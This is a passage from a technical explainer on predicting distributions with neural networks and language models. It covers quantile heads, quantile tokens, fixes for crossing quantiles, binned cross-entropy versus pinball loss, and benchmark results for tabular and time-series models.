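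Claude Sonnet 4 made the same error when predicting how long questions on the programming site Stack Overflow would wait for an answer. According to *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, the model tended to set the high quantiles too low. Its average error across nine quantiles was 145%, compared with 84% for the best of the much smaller models trained for the task.

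The forecasting company FutureSearch found that agents including Claude Opus 4.6 were sometimes too cautious rather than overconfident. Its example was a yes-or-no question, which calls for a probability instead of an interval, about whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for whole distributions over averages in public datasets, such as the mean weight of US adults with diabetes. Such a mean is a fixed quantity, so a good distribution for it is much narrower than the spread of individual weights. The models' distributions were roughly as good as estimates from five real data points. On company finance, the CRPS of OpenAI's o4-mini was about equal to that of a five-point estimate, while on health it was 1.2 times as high and on salaries 2.4 times as high.

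The intervals a model states can also differ from the spread of its answers. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on estimation questions answered with a power of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The paper compared the intervals the model wrote when asked for them with ranges built from the probabilities it gave to each possible answer.

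| Requested level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage of ranges from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Intervals based on the spread of the model's answers, which a probe like that of Piskorz and colleagues estimates, therefore had better coverage than the stated intervals. Their coverage was still too low, especially at 99%, perhaps partly because only the 20 most probable tokens were available. At 90%, their interval score was worse than that of the stated intervals (33.3 against 27.9), despite the better coverage.

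The coverage of the stated intervals hardly rises with the requested level. To explain this, Epstein and colleagues propose that each time a model answers, it uses only a slice of its own distribution, which starts at a random position and contains a share β of the probability. A stated interval at level 1 − α then contains β(1 − α) of the full distribution. With β at 0.65, this predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, roughly what they measured.

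If the theory holds, asking the same question many times and taking the α/2 quantile of the stated lower ends would correct the problem. The share of the distribution below a stated lower end is I + βα/2, where the starting position I is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. The α/2 quantile of I is (1 − β)α/2, so the α/2 quantile of the stated lower ends lies at (1 − β)α/2 + βα/2 = α/2, which is the right level. Taking a quantile of quantile estimates made the intervals too wide when the pinball loss had empirical quantiles as targets, because those estimates were already centred on the true quantile. Here the estimates lie too far inside the true quantile, and the extra width corrects for this.

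## Predicting several quantiles with one network

To predict several quantiles, a designer can train a separate network for each level, share one trunk across all levels, or give a single network the level as an input. The choice affects the amount of computation, the accuracy and the frequency of quantile crossing, where the model predicts a lower value for a higher level than for a lower one.

### Separate networks and shared trunks

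The simplest design is a separate network for each quantile level, as Piskorz and colleagues assumed for their probe. Each network minimises the pinball loss at its own level, so improving the predictions at one level can't worsen those at another. But seven levels need seven training runs, and each network has to learn separately which inputs matter.

In the shared design, a trunk turns the input into one list of activations, h, and each level has its own output, usually a weighted sum:

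q_j = w_j · h + b_j

If h has 100 entries, each extra level adds only 101 weights.

*Beyond expectation* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2018) compared separate networks for each quantile with one shared network on taxi demand in New York. The task was to predict the number of pickups an hour ahead in each of 144 cells around Manhattan. The separate networks had a total pinball loss of 2,852 on the test data, against 2,857 for the shared network, a gap smaller than the variation between the shared network's training runs. On average, the quantiles crossed about 292,000 times with separate networks and about 400 times with the shared network. The shared network also predicted the mean, with a slightly smaller average error than a network trained for the mean alone (5.91 pickups against 5.96).

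### The level as an input

In *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (2018), Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz trained a single network that takes an input x and a level τ and returns the quantile at that level. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take an example with input x and outcome y.
2. Draw τ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
3. Compute the network's prediction for x and τ.
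4. Score the prediction with the pinball loss at the same τ.

Since τ is uniform, the expected loss is half the CRPS, without the uneven weights that a fixed set of levels can introduce. One random level per example is enough. *Positional Encoder Graph Quantile Neural Networks for Geographic Data* (2024) points out that drawing more levels leads to the same gradient as batches grow.

The simplest way to supply the quantile level τ is to append it to the input x. The network in *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) instead processes τ in a separate branch. One branch turns x into a list of features, and the other expands τ into 32 cosine values and turns those into a list of the same length. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the level can strengthen or weaken each feature, and a final layer computes the quantile.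 The feature branch runs only once per input, however many levels the user requests.

The user can request any level without retraining, but the network has a harder task. Only 5% of the random levels lie outside the range from 0.025 to 0.975, so the ends of a 95% interval get little direct training. *Tube Loss* (2024), citing an earlier comparison, reports that this method reaches nominal coverage less well than methods that train only the two ends of an interval. The predicted quantiles can also be out of order. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUTCC Quantile Uncertainty Training and Conformal Calibration for Imaging Inverse Problems*, trained such a network to restore noisy images and found that this happened rarely, in background regions.

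### Quantile tokens

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a list of activations for every token in its input. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between these lists. Vedula and colleagues computed all their quantiles from the list for a single token, so that list had to hold everything the model had inferred about the distribution.

In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu and colleagues added 99 special tokens to the end of the text, one for each quantile level from 0.01 to 0.99. The predicted quantile at each level is a weighted sum of the final activations at its token. The weights are the same for every level, so the predictions differ only because the activations do. For a programming question, the token for 0.1 might attend to a popular tag that suggests a quick answer, while the token for 0.9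 might attend to the complexity of the code. The Airbnb inputs average 385 tokens, so the special tokens lengthen them by about a quarter.

They fine-tuned four Qwen3 language models on 768,000 Airbnb listings and tested them on 50,000 others. Each input again included eight similar listings from the same city, with nine price quantiles for each. The baseline had the same information but computed all 99 quantiles from one shared list of activations. Both used the absolute error on empirical quantiles, which can give very narrow intervals, as shown in the previous section.

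| Parameters | Average error, shared → tokens | 95% width, shared → tokens | CRPS skill score, shared → tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 29.3% → 27.2% | 22.80% → 5.45% | 0.4588 → 0.4677 |
| 4 billion | 27.8% → 26.9% | 15.08% → 7.17% | 0.4700 → 0.4700 |
| 8 billion | 26.6% → 26.6% | 9.48% → 5.44% | 0.4800 → 0.4700 |
| 14 billion | 28.0% → 26.4% | 22.98% → 7.39% | 0.4754 → 0.4741 |

Widths are again relative to the median price. The interval runs from the 0.02 to the 0.98 quantile, the closest available pair, so it is really a 96% interval.

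On the Stack Overflow waiting times, with only 46,500 training questions, the tokens cut the 4-billion-parameter model's average error from 99% to 84% and raised its skill score from 0.300 to 0.338. The similar examples mattered more there, since the baseline without them had an error of 267% and a skill score of 0.067.

### Why narrower is not the same as better

Zhu and colleagues present the narrower intervals as an improvement, but width is useful only alongside coverage, or in a score that combines the two. A model that predicted its median at all 99 levels would have zero-width intervals and almost no coverage.

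In the interval score for a 96% interval, each dollar by which the price falls outside the interval counts as much as $50 of width. On a listing with a median price of $100, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's interval shrank by $17.35, which improves the score only if the average miss grew by less than 35 cents.

The CRPS rewards both accuracy and a realistic spread. The rise in the skill score from 0.4588 to 0.4677 means the CRPS fell by 1.6%, a modest gain compared with the narrowing of the intervals to a quarter of their width. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the tokens gave better medians but a worse CRPS, so the spread they predicted was probably too narrow. On listings from Los Angeles, a city left out of training, the tokens had the better skill score at all four model sizes.

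In Rodrigues and Pereira's taxi experiment, the 90% intervals from linear quantile regression were 28.5 pickups wide on average and contained 84.9% of outcomes. Those from the shared network averaged 25.6 pickups and contained 89.9%, so the narrower intervals were clearly better in this case.

### How quantiles cross

Suppose a network predicts delivery times of 23 minutes at level 0.25, 30 at level 0.5 and 28 at level 0.75. Taken literally, half of the deliveries take at most 30 minutes and three quarters take at most 28, which no distribution allows. The interval from the median to the 0.75 quantile should contain a quarter of the deliveries, but its width is −2 minutes.

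Predicted quantiles usually cross because the estimates at different levels have different errors. For a standard normal distribution, the quantiles at 0.5 and 0.55 are 0.126 apart. If each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions cross for about 19% of inputs. If a shared trunk gives the errors a correlation of 0.9, they cross for only about one input in 400. This helps explain why sharing nearly eliminated crossing in the taxi data but did not rule it out.

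Predicted quantiles are more likely to cross when their levels are close together or when outcomes vary little at the given input, because smaller errors are then enough to reverse their order. A model that is too simple can also force a crossing, since two straight lines with different slopes must meet somewhere. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) shows crossing in school test scores predicted from earlier scores. The test has a maximum score, which brings the quantiles close together for the strongest pupils, and separately fitted quantiles cross there.

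### Sorting and isotonic correction

The easiest remedy is to sort the predictions, which turns 30 and 28 into 28 and 30. This cannot raise the summed pinball loss if all levels have equal weight. To see why, take the form of the loss that led to the softplus version:

τ(y − q) + max(0, q − y)

The second term does not contain τ, so its sum over the levels does not depend on the order of the values. Swapping a crossed pair therefore changes only the sum of the first terms, which falls by the difference between the levels times the difference between the values, here 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, whatever the outcome. Repeated swaps of this kind can sort any list.

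Fakoor and colleagues proved the same result by checking each possible position of the outcome, and extended it to isotonic correction, which finds the non-decreasing list closest to the predictions in squared distance. Isotonic correction replaces neighbouring values that are out of order with their average, so 30 and 28 both become 29. They also proposed the min-max sweep, which is faster but lacks this guarantee. It starts at the median and moves outwards, raising any higher quantile that is too low and lowering any lower quantile that is too high.

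| Method | Values at 0.5 and 0.75 | Loss if outcome is 20 | Loss if 29 | Loss if 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 28 | 7.00 | 1.25 | 14.00 |
| Sorting | 28, 30 | 6.50 | 0.75 | 13.50 |
| Isotonic correction | 29, 29 | 6.75 | 0.00 | 13.75 |
| Min-max sweep | 30, 30 | 7.50 | 0.75 | 12.50 |

The guarantee that sorting doesn't raise the loss depends on equal weights. Suppose a model predicts 19 minutes at level 0.025 and 17 at level 0.05, and the delivery takes 15. If the levels are weighted by their CRPS shares from the section on quantile levels, 3.75% and 11.25%, sorting raises the weighted loss from 0.36 to 0.50 because it moves the worse prediction, 19, to the level with the larger weight.

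Both corrections take very little computation, but neither adds information to the predictions. Frequent crossing is a sign that the model has learned the wrong shape for the distribution, and a correction at prediction time hides that sign. Sorting can also move a value to a different quantile level from the one the network predicted it for. Isotonic correction creates ties, which assign all the probability between the tied levels to a single value. In the example, a quarter of all deliveries would take exactly 29 minutes.

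### Penalties and constraints during training

Another remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever two levels are out of order. Fakoor and colleagues use

λ × max(0, lower-level quantile − higher-level quantile + δ)

summed over pairs of levels. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the margin δ asks for a minimum gap. With δ = 1, the pair 30 and 28 adds 3λ to the loss. Since a sensible gap depends on the levels, they also tried margins proportional to the gaps between the empirical quantiles of the model's errors.

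Hatalis, Lamadrid and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation*, used a smooth non-crossing penalty for wind power forecasts. Yadav, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*, combined a non-crossing penalty with several other terms to train a network that maps building heights, tree heights and biomass from satellite images. One of these other terms narrows the interval wherever the median is accurate. This pulls the outputs away from the true quantiles, which a non-crossing penalty does not do if its margins are smaller than the true gaps between quantiles.

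A crossing penalty requires tuning and does not guarantee that the predicted quantiles will be in order at new inputs. Hard constraints can enforce order during training, but Fakoor and colleagues note that they add computation and typically apply only at a chosen set of inputs. Across 34 datasets, every remedy they tested improved the average score slightly. Penalties with adaptive margins, combined with a min-max sweep during training, did best, but the gain was so small that they generally preferred a simple penalty followed by sorting.

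### Outputs built from positive increments

A network can also make crossing impossible by predicting the lowest quantile and the gaps above it. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) does this for survival times on a logarithmic scale. One head outputs the lowest quantile and another outputs a raw number for each gap. The softplus function makes each gap positive, and a running sum starting from the lowest quantile gives the rest. For the delivery forecast in the section on quantile levels, the lowest quantile would be 17 minutes and the gaps 1, 5, 5, 7, 20 and 10 minutes, so the other quantiles would be 18, 23, 28, 35, 55 and 65 minutes.

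The cost is that the levels depend on one another. An error in the first gap shifts all six quantiles above it. With many levels, small errors can also accumulate, as in a comparison that Zhu and colleagues ran with their 4-billion-parameter model on Airbnb validation data:

| Method | Average error | CRPS skill score | 95% width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.55% | 0.4682 | 3.55% |
| Positive increments | 26.51% | 0.4749 | 7.16% |
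| Sorting | 26.35% | 0.4701 | 3.55% |

The increments doubled the width of the intervals. There are 96 gaps between levels 0.02 and 0.98, so an extra 0.0004 per gap, on the logarithmic scale used in training, would be enough to do this. Zhu and colleagues treat the extra width as a drawback of this method, but the method had the best skill score, so the wider intervals may well have been more realistic.

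### From 999 quantiles to a distribution

Some users need a density, a mean or the probability of exceeding a deadline, and a list of quantiles gives none of these directly. *TabICLv2* converts its 999 predicted quantiles into a full distribution in four steps.

The model sorts its quantiles by default to keep them in order, and offers isotonic correction as an option. Isotonic correction takes fewer operations in theory, but each merge depends on earlier ones, so it is hard to run in parallel on a GPU. Sorting is faster, and it is good enough because crossings are rare in the model's predictions.

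**Interpolating.** Straight lines connect neighbouring quantiles.

**Adding tails.** Below level 0.001 and above 0.999, the model assumes exponential tails. If q_R is the highest predicted quantile and α_R its level, the quantile at a higher level α is

Q(α) = q_R − β ln((1 − α)/(1 − α_R))

A straight-line fit to the outermost 20 quantiles, plotted against ln(1 − α), gives the scale β. The lower tail works the same way.

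**Computing the density and the mean.** The density between two quantiles is the difference between their levels divided by the difference between their values. The quantiles must be in order before the density is computed, because a crossing would make it negative. The mean is the area under the quantile function, and the area under each straight segment and each tail has an exact formula.

The same recipe works on the seven delivery quantiles, although it then relies much more on interpolation. Between 28 and 35 minutes, the density is 0.25/7, or 3.6% of deliveries per minute. Between 35 and 55 minutes, it is 0.2/20, or 1%. With only two quantiles to fit on each side, the upper tail has a scale of 10/ln 2 = 14.4 minutes and the lower tail 1/ln 2 = 1.4 minutes. The probability of waiting more than 90 minutes is 0.025 × e^(−25/14.4), or about 0.4%. The mean is the sum of three parts:

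0.39 (lower tail) + 29.29 (between 17 and 65 minutes) + 1.99 (upper tail) = 31.7 minutes

The plain average of the seven quantiles is 34.4 minutes, but it overweights the tails. TabICLv2 predicts quantiles at 999 evenly spaced levels, so it can use the plain average for single-number predictions.

Of these results, the density is the most sensitive to errors in the predicted quantiles. Near the median of a standard normal distribution, neighbouring quantiles in the 999-level set are only 0.0025 apart. If one of them is 0.001 too high, the density falls by 29% on one side and rises by 66% on the other, while the cumulative probabilities barely change. The tails again depend on the assumed shape. In tests on four simulated datasets, including one with occasional large errors, *TabICLv2* shows predicted densities and cumulative probabilities close to the true curves. The comparison was visual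 and all four datasets had only one input, so it checks that the conversion works but does not measure its accuracy on real data.

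## Cross-entropy over bins as an alternative to pinball loss

A network can also estimate a distribution by classification. The designer divides the range of possible outcomes into intervals, called bins, and trains the network with cross-entropy to predict the probability of each bin. The cumulative sums of these probabilities give any quantile. Some of the strongest current models for tabular data work this way and others predict quantiles, so benchmarks from 2026 can compare the two approaches.

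### Reading quantiles from five bins

Suppose a model of delivery times has five bins, each ten minutes wide. Its last layer outputs one raw score per bin. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. For tonight's order, the model predicts:

| Minutes | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 |
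|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 45% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Running total | 10% | 55% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

The running total rises from 10% at 20 minutes to 55% at 30 minutes, so the median lies 40/45 of the way through that bin, at 28.9 minutes. The 0.05 quantile is halfway through the lowest bin, at 15 minutes, and the 0.95 quantile is exactly 50 minutes. The 90% prediction interval runs from 15 to 50 minutes. These readings assume that outcomes are spread evenly within each bin.

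Any other level works the same way without retraining. The quantiles cannot cross, because the running total never falls. The table also directly gives some probabilities that a list of quantiles gives only after a conversion, such as the 5% probability of waiting more than 50 minutes.

If the delivery takes 34 minutes, the correct category is the bin from 30 to 40, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. Over many deliveries, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each bin equals the true share of outcomes in it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy and the pinball loss would therefore lead to the same distribution, apart from the detail lost inside the bins, but their predictions can differ when data is limited.

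### Distance from the outcome

Forecast A in the next table is the one above. Forecast B swaps the probabilities of the two lowest bins, which moves 35% of the probability further from the outcome of 34 minutes.

| | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | Cross-entropy | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 10% | 45% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 1.39 | 3.4 minutes |
| Forecast B | 45% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 1.39 | 5.3 minutes |

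Both forecasts have the same cross-entropy, because it depends only on the probability assigned to the correct bin. Forecast B's CRPS is more than 50% higher than the other's.

The gradients differ in the same way. For cross-entropy, the gradient for each bin's raw score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the bin is correct. Under forecast A, the gradient is −0.75 for the correct bin, +0.45 for the bin from 20 to 30 and +0.05 for the bin from 50 to 60. Training therefore pushes down the neighbouring bin hardest, although 34 minutes is close to it, and the network has to learn from many examples that neighbouring bins tend to have similar probabilities. With the pinball loss, a training step on the same outcome raises every predicted quantile below 34 minutes and lowers every one above it.

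Cross-entropy is more sensitive than the CRPS to missing probability in the tails. Suppose the delivery takes 55 minutes, which falls in the top bin, and a model has moved probability from that bin into the one below, leaving 0.1% instead of 5%. The cross-entropy rises from 3.0 to 6.9, while the CRPS rises only from 18.2 to 19.0 minutes. Training with cross-entropy therefore strongly pushes a model to keep some probability wherever outcomes occasionally fall.

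### Gaussian-smoothed targets

HL-Gauss, a method that Imani and White proposed in 2018, makes cross-entropy depend partly on distance. Instead of assigning the whole target to the correct bin, it centres a bell curve with standard deviation σ on the outcome y and gives each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it. For a bin from l to r, the target probability is

p = [Φ((r − y)/σ) − Φ((l − y)/σ)] / Z

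Here Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution, and Z rescales the targets so that they add up to 1. For an outcome of 34 minutes and σ = 7.5, the five targets are 3.0%, 26.6%, 49.2%, 19.6% and 1.6%. To compute the loss, we multiply each bin's target by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability and add up the results. The loss is 1.38 for forecast A and 1.74 for forecast B, so the forecast with more probability near the outcome now has the lower loss.

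The effect reaches only a few standard deviations. If the range extended to 200 minutes, the targets for the bins from 90 to 100 and from 190 to 200 would both be practically zero, so probability in either bin would change the loss by the same amount.

The smoothing also makes the model learn the distribution of the outcomes with noise added, as the smoothed pinball loss does. If the true outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, then with σ = 7.5 the model learns a standard deviation of √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5 minutes, and its 95% intervals are 25% too wide. The mean stays the same, apart from small effects at the ends of the range. HL-Gauss can therefore give good single-number predictions but poor intervals, unless σ is small compared with the real spread.

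### The range and width of the bins

The designer has to fix the range of the bins before training. The five-bin model can't predict a delivery longer than 60 minutes, and a training example of 75 minutes falls outside every bin. Putting it in the top bin teaches the model that the delivery took less than an hour. A network trained with pinball loss can predict quantiles of any value, although it doesn't describe the distribution beyond its lowest and highest quantile levels.

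A wide range protects against this but wastes bins. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, a comparison by researchers at the technology company Yandex, takes the range between the 0.005 and 0.995 quantiles of the training outcomes and extends it by its own length on each side. Only a third of its equal-width bins therefore cover the range that holds 99% of the training data. The number of bins varied from 32 to 1,024, and with 32, about 11 cover that range.

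Narrow bins give more detail, but each one receives fewer training examples. If 1,000 deliveries fall into 1,024 bins, the average bin has less than one delivery. Smoothed targets help because each outcome also trains nearby bins.

Equal-width bins work well when the target's size varies little. If the target ranges from 1 to 10,000, even 1,000 equal bins are ten units wide, so all values below 10 share one bin. Only a few bins are needed if each spans a factor of ten, but the resulting intervals are very coarse. The probe by Piskorz and colleagues uses bins like these to predict the order of magnitude and quantile outputs to predict the finer detail.

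### Eighteen losses on 41 datasets

The Yandex comparison, from October 2026, trained a plain network with each of 18 losses on 41 tabular datasets. For each combination, it tried up to 100 settings, then trained the best one 15 times from different random starts. Most of the losses did not consistently beat a well-tuned squared error. The three that stood out were the pinball loss, HL-Gauss, and soft binning, which spreads the target over the bins according to the distance of their centres from the outcome. Plain binned cross-entropy was also tested but did not stand out, which suggests that smoothing the target matters.

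HL-Gauss and the pinball loss were then tested on three more elaborate network designs for tabular data. The table gives the median reduction in root mean squared error (RMSE) relative to the same network trained on the squared error. A win means that the average RMSE plus one standard deviation was below the squared-error network's average RMSE.

| Network | Pinball: reduction | Pinball: wins, ties, losses | HL-Gauss: reduction | HL-Gauss: wins, ties, losses |
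|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (MLP) | 0.55% | 21, 15, 5 | 0.65% | 19, 17, 5 |
| TabM | 0.58% | 20, 16, 5 | 0.54% | 17, 19, 5 |
| RealMLP | 0.40% | 20, 16, 5 | 0.12% | 13, 17, 11 |
| TabPack | 0.46% | 18, 21, 2 | 0.06% | 8, 20, 13 |

The pinball loss was more dependable than HL-Gauss. With every network, it won on far more datasets than it lost on. HL-Gauss did about as well on the plain network and TabM, but on TabPack it lost more often than it won. The gains are small. On the plain network, keeping the squared error and changing only the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) reduced the median error by 1.5%.

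These results only measure single-number predictions. For the RMSE, the quantile network output the average of its quantiles, and the binned network output the average of its bin centres, weighted by their probabilities. Squared error has an advantage here because it trains directly for the measure, so the gains of the other losses are probably a side effect of learning the whole distribution. But a model whose intervals were 25% too wide could have the same RMSE. The same limitation applies to the preliminary tests behind *TabICLv2*'s choice of 999 quantiles, in which the pinball loss beat both squared error and an earlier binned method on RMSE.

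### Tests of the whole distribution

Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Like TabICLv2, the TabPFN-3 model reads a table of examples and predicts the outcomes for new rows without further training. It outputs probabilities for bins and finds quantiles by inverting the resulting CDF. Its developers compared it with four other methods on the pinball loss, averaged over levels from 0.1 to 0.9. TabPFN-3 came first, ahead of TabICLv2, which had been trained on the pinball loss.

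This test comes from the model's own developers, and it is also weak evidence about the effect of the loss because the models differ in other ways. TabPFN-3 has about 58 million parameters, roughly twice as many as TabICLv2, and its developers built on TabICLv2's architecture and used different training data. The test also covers only levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which excludes the ends of a 95% interval.

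Quantile and binned outputs performed almost equally well in an independent benchmark, *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), which ranked models by CRPS on 101 datasets with at most 2,400 training rows each. As of 8 September 2026, the average rank was 8.72 for EXAONE Tabular, which predicts quantiles, and 8.73 for TabPFN-3, which predicts probabilities over bins. TabICLv2 was next, with an average rank of about 14. The differences between these three models were negligible by the benchmark's own measure of effect size.

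ScoringBench also includes versions of one binned model, RealTabPFN-2.5, that the authors trained further with other losses. This comes closer to isolating the loss, since the bins and the architecture stay the same. Its average rank improved from 18.2 to 11.1 after further training with the continuous ranked logarithmic score:

−∫ ln |F(x) + 1{y ≤ x} − 1| dx

At every threshold x, the forecast gives a probability that the outcome is at most x. This is a yes-or-no prediction, and its cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The score adds up these cross-entropies over all thresholds. Probability placed farther from the outcome worsens the predictions at more thresholds, so a designer can keep bins as the output and still train with a loss that depends on distance. The improvement in the scores was small, however, and some of it may come from the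 extra training rather than the choice of loss.

Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, compared two binned TabPFN models with the quantile version of TabICL on 39 datasets and found that the ranking depends on the measure. The binned models led at every sample size on log-likelihood, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 training rows, TabPFN had an average rank of 1.9 and TabICL 3.8. However, TabICL did best of all the methods on CRPS with 20,000 rows, with an average rank of 1.7.

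Each kind of output therefore did well on the measure closest to its own training loss. Converting quantiles to a density, which the CRPS doesn't require, may also explain part of the gap. Izbicki and Rodrigues interpolated 199 quantiles from TabICL into a CDF and differentiated it, which magnifies small errors in the quantiles.

Bins have a clearer advantage when outcomes take only a few distinct values. The benchmark included a small binned network trained separately on each dataset with plain cross-entropy. On a dataset of shop purchases, whose amounts cluster at particular values, the network beat TabPFN-2.5 even with 20,000 rows because it could put high probability in a few narrow bins.

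Neither kind of output guarantees correct coverage. In *TABRELIBENCH*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 90% intervals on 81 regression datasets. The intervals of the seven pretrained tabular models generally covered close to 90% of outcomes, though those of TabPFN-3 and its predecessor TabPFN-2.5 covered too few. They also measured coverage in the worst slab, a slice of the inputs selected for its low coverage. Every model's coverage was lower there, but TabICLv2's stayed close to 90%. TabPFN-3.5, the successor to TabPFN-3, had the best average rank on CRPS, so the model that scores best on the whole distribution does not always have the best coverage.

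Which method is best calibrated also depends on the amount of data. Izbicki and Rodrigues found that the TabPFN models were among the best calibrated with 50 rows, but from 5,000 rows up, they fell to ranks of 7 to 9. At those sizes, the best calibrated method was usually a mixture density network, which predicts a weighted combination of several bell curves and is trained separately on each dataset.

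### Why forecasting models moved to quantile heads

The original Chronos, a time series model that Amazon released in 2024, treated forecasting as language modelling. It rescaled each series, divided the range from −15 to 15 into about 4,000 bins and represented each value by the token for its bin. A transformer learned to predict the next token by minimizing cross-entropy. To forecast, the model sampled one token at a time, appending each to the series, and repeated this process to get a set of possible futures.

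Step-by-step sampling takes a lot of computation, since 20 sampled futures of 64 steps need 1,280 draws. The quantiles estimated from 20 samples are also noisy, especially in the tails, and a series with a strong upward trend can leave the fixed range. Chronos-Bolt and later Chronos-2 replaced the tokens with a quantile head that predicts several future steps at once. The main gain was speed, which came from dropping the step-by-step sampling as well as from the change of loss.

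In Prior Labs' tests on 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2, the quantile model, reduced the probabilistic error by 47.3% relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last season. A version of TabPFN-3 adapted to time series came second with 43.1%. The two models differ in so many ways that the loss may not explain the gap.

Toto 2.0 switched to quantiles from a mixture distribution, which had become numerically unstable. A likely cause is that the loss for a continuous density has no lower limit. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, centred on the outcome, the negative log-likelihood is ln s + 0.92, which keeps falling as s shrinks. On a series that stays at zero for long stretches, the model can lower the loss indefinitely by narrowing one component of the mixture around zero. The gradients grow in proportion to 1/s, so at s = 0.001 they are on the order of 1,000.

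Pinball loss and binned cross-entropy both avoid this. The pinball loss gradient for one outcome never exceeds 1 in size. With bins, the loss cannot fall below zero because no probability can exceed 1, and the gradient for each raw score stays between −1 and 1.

### Bins made of digits

A language model that writes a number one digit at a time also predicts probabilities for bins. Suppose it is about to write a two-digit number and gives a 60% probability to a first digit of 2 and 30% to a first digit of 3. These are the probabilities of the bins 20–29 and 30–39. The second digit then divides each bin into ten smaller ones.

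Ordinary training scores each digit with cross-entropy. If the correct number is 34 and the model gives the first digit 3 a probability of 30% and then the second digit 4 a probability of 10%, the loss is −ln 0.3 − ln 0.1 = 3.51. This equals −ln 0.03, the cross-entropy for the single number 34 among a hundred bins. The loss therefore has the same drawback as plain binned cross-entropy, which is that it ignores how far a wrong number is from the correct one. If the correct number is 30, probability on 29 counts the same as probability on 99.

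The digit probabilities also give exact interval probabilities without any sampling. If all second digits are equally likely, then

P(number ≤ 34) = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75

so 34 is the 0.75 quantile. To find the median, the calculation starts with the first digit, whose running total passes 50% at 2. The remaining target is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 of the probability within that bin, which the second digit reaches at 8, so the median is 28. Each quantile takes one pass through the network per digit, whereas a quantile estimated from 100 sampled answers contains sampling noise.

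Numbers of unknown length make this harder. After writing 3, a model might stop or continue to 34 or 340, so one prefix covers several separate intervals, and the calculation has to account for each possible length. If the format starts with the order of magnitude, each prefix covers a single interval.

These cumulative probabilities are smooth functions of the network's outputs, so a designer can also train on them directly. One option is the exact likelihood of an interval. If a delivery is known only to have taken between 30 and 39 minutes, and the model gives that interval probability 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and the designer doesn't have to choose a single target number. Another option is the CRPS, which restores the dependence on distance but takes more compute. Computing the full CDF takes up to 11 passes for a two-digit number, one for the first digit and one after each possible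 first digit, and up to 111 for a three-digit number.

The Yandex comparison included a smaller version of digit-by-digit prediction, which Song and Bahri had proposed for ordinary regression. This version adds a small digit-predicting head to a network and trains both with cross-entropy on the digits. One variant first rescales every target to between 0 and 1, and the other predicts a sign, an exponent and then the leading digits. Neither variant was among the three losses that stood out on RMSE.

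## Training cross-entropy and pinball terms together

Some models train with both cross-entropy and the pinball loss. Cross-entropy trains a classifier for a coarse question, such as how large a number is or whether it is zero, and the pinball loss trains quantiles that give a more detailed prediction. The two losses have different scales, so adding them can unintentionally favour one. They may also need different amounts of training.

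### How the probe splits a number

Piskorz and colleagues write each time series as text and run it through Llama-2-7B once. They take the last token's activations from the final eight layers, 4,096 numbers per layer, and join them into a list of 32,768. This list is the probe's only information about the series.

For each quantile level, the probe has a classifier and a regressor, which their estimate of the computation counts as separate networks with one hidden layer of 512 units each. The classifier predicts the order of magnitude of the quantile:

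m(y) = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, so 350 has order 2 and 0.042 has order −2. The regressor predicts the value divided by 10^m, which is 3.5 for 350 and 4.2 for 0.042. Except for very small numbers, this rescaled value has an absolute value between 1 and 10, and it keeps the original sign. Multiplying it by 10^m gives the prediction. The regressor takes the scale 10^m as an extra input and runs once for every order, so it returns a separate rescaled value for each.

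The training loss adds two terms for every level s:

L = Σₛ (α × cross-entropyₛ + β × pinballₛ)

The correct category in the cross-entropy is the order of magnitude of the empirical quantile at that level, computed from the language model's 100 sampled answers. The pinball term compares the regressor's output with each answer divided by the same power of ten.

Suppose the median of the answers is 28, so the correct order is 1. If the classifier gives that order a probability of 80%, the cross-entropy is 0.22. If the regressor outputs 3.0, which stands for 30, an answer of 34 becomes 3.4 and adds a pinball loss of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The paper's formula includes only the weight β, but its settings list both α = 100 and β = 50. With α on the cross-entropy and β on the pinball loss, the example adds 100 × 0.22 + 50 × 0.2 = 32 to the loss.

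### Why one regressor struggles

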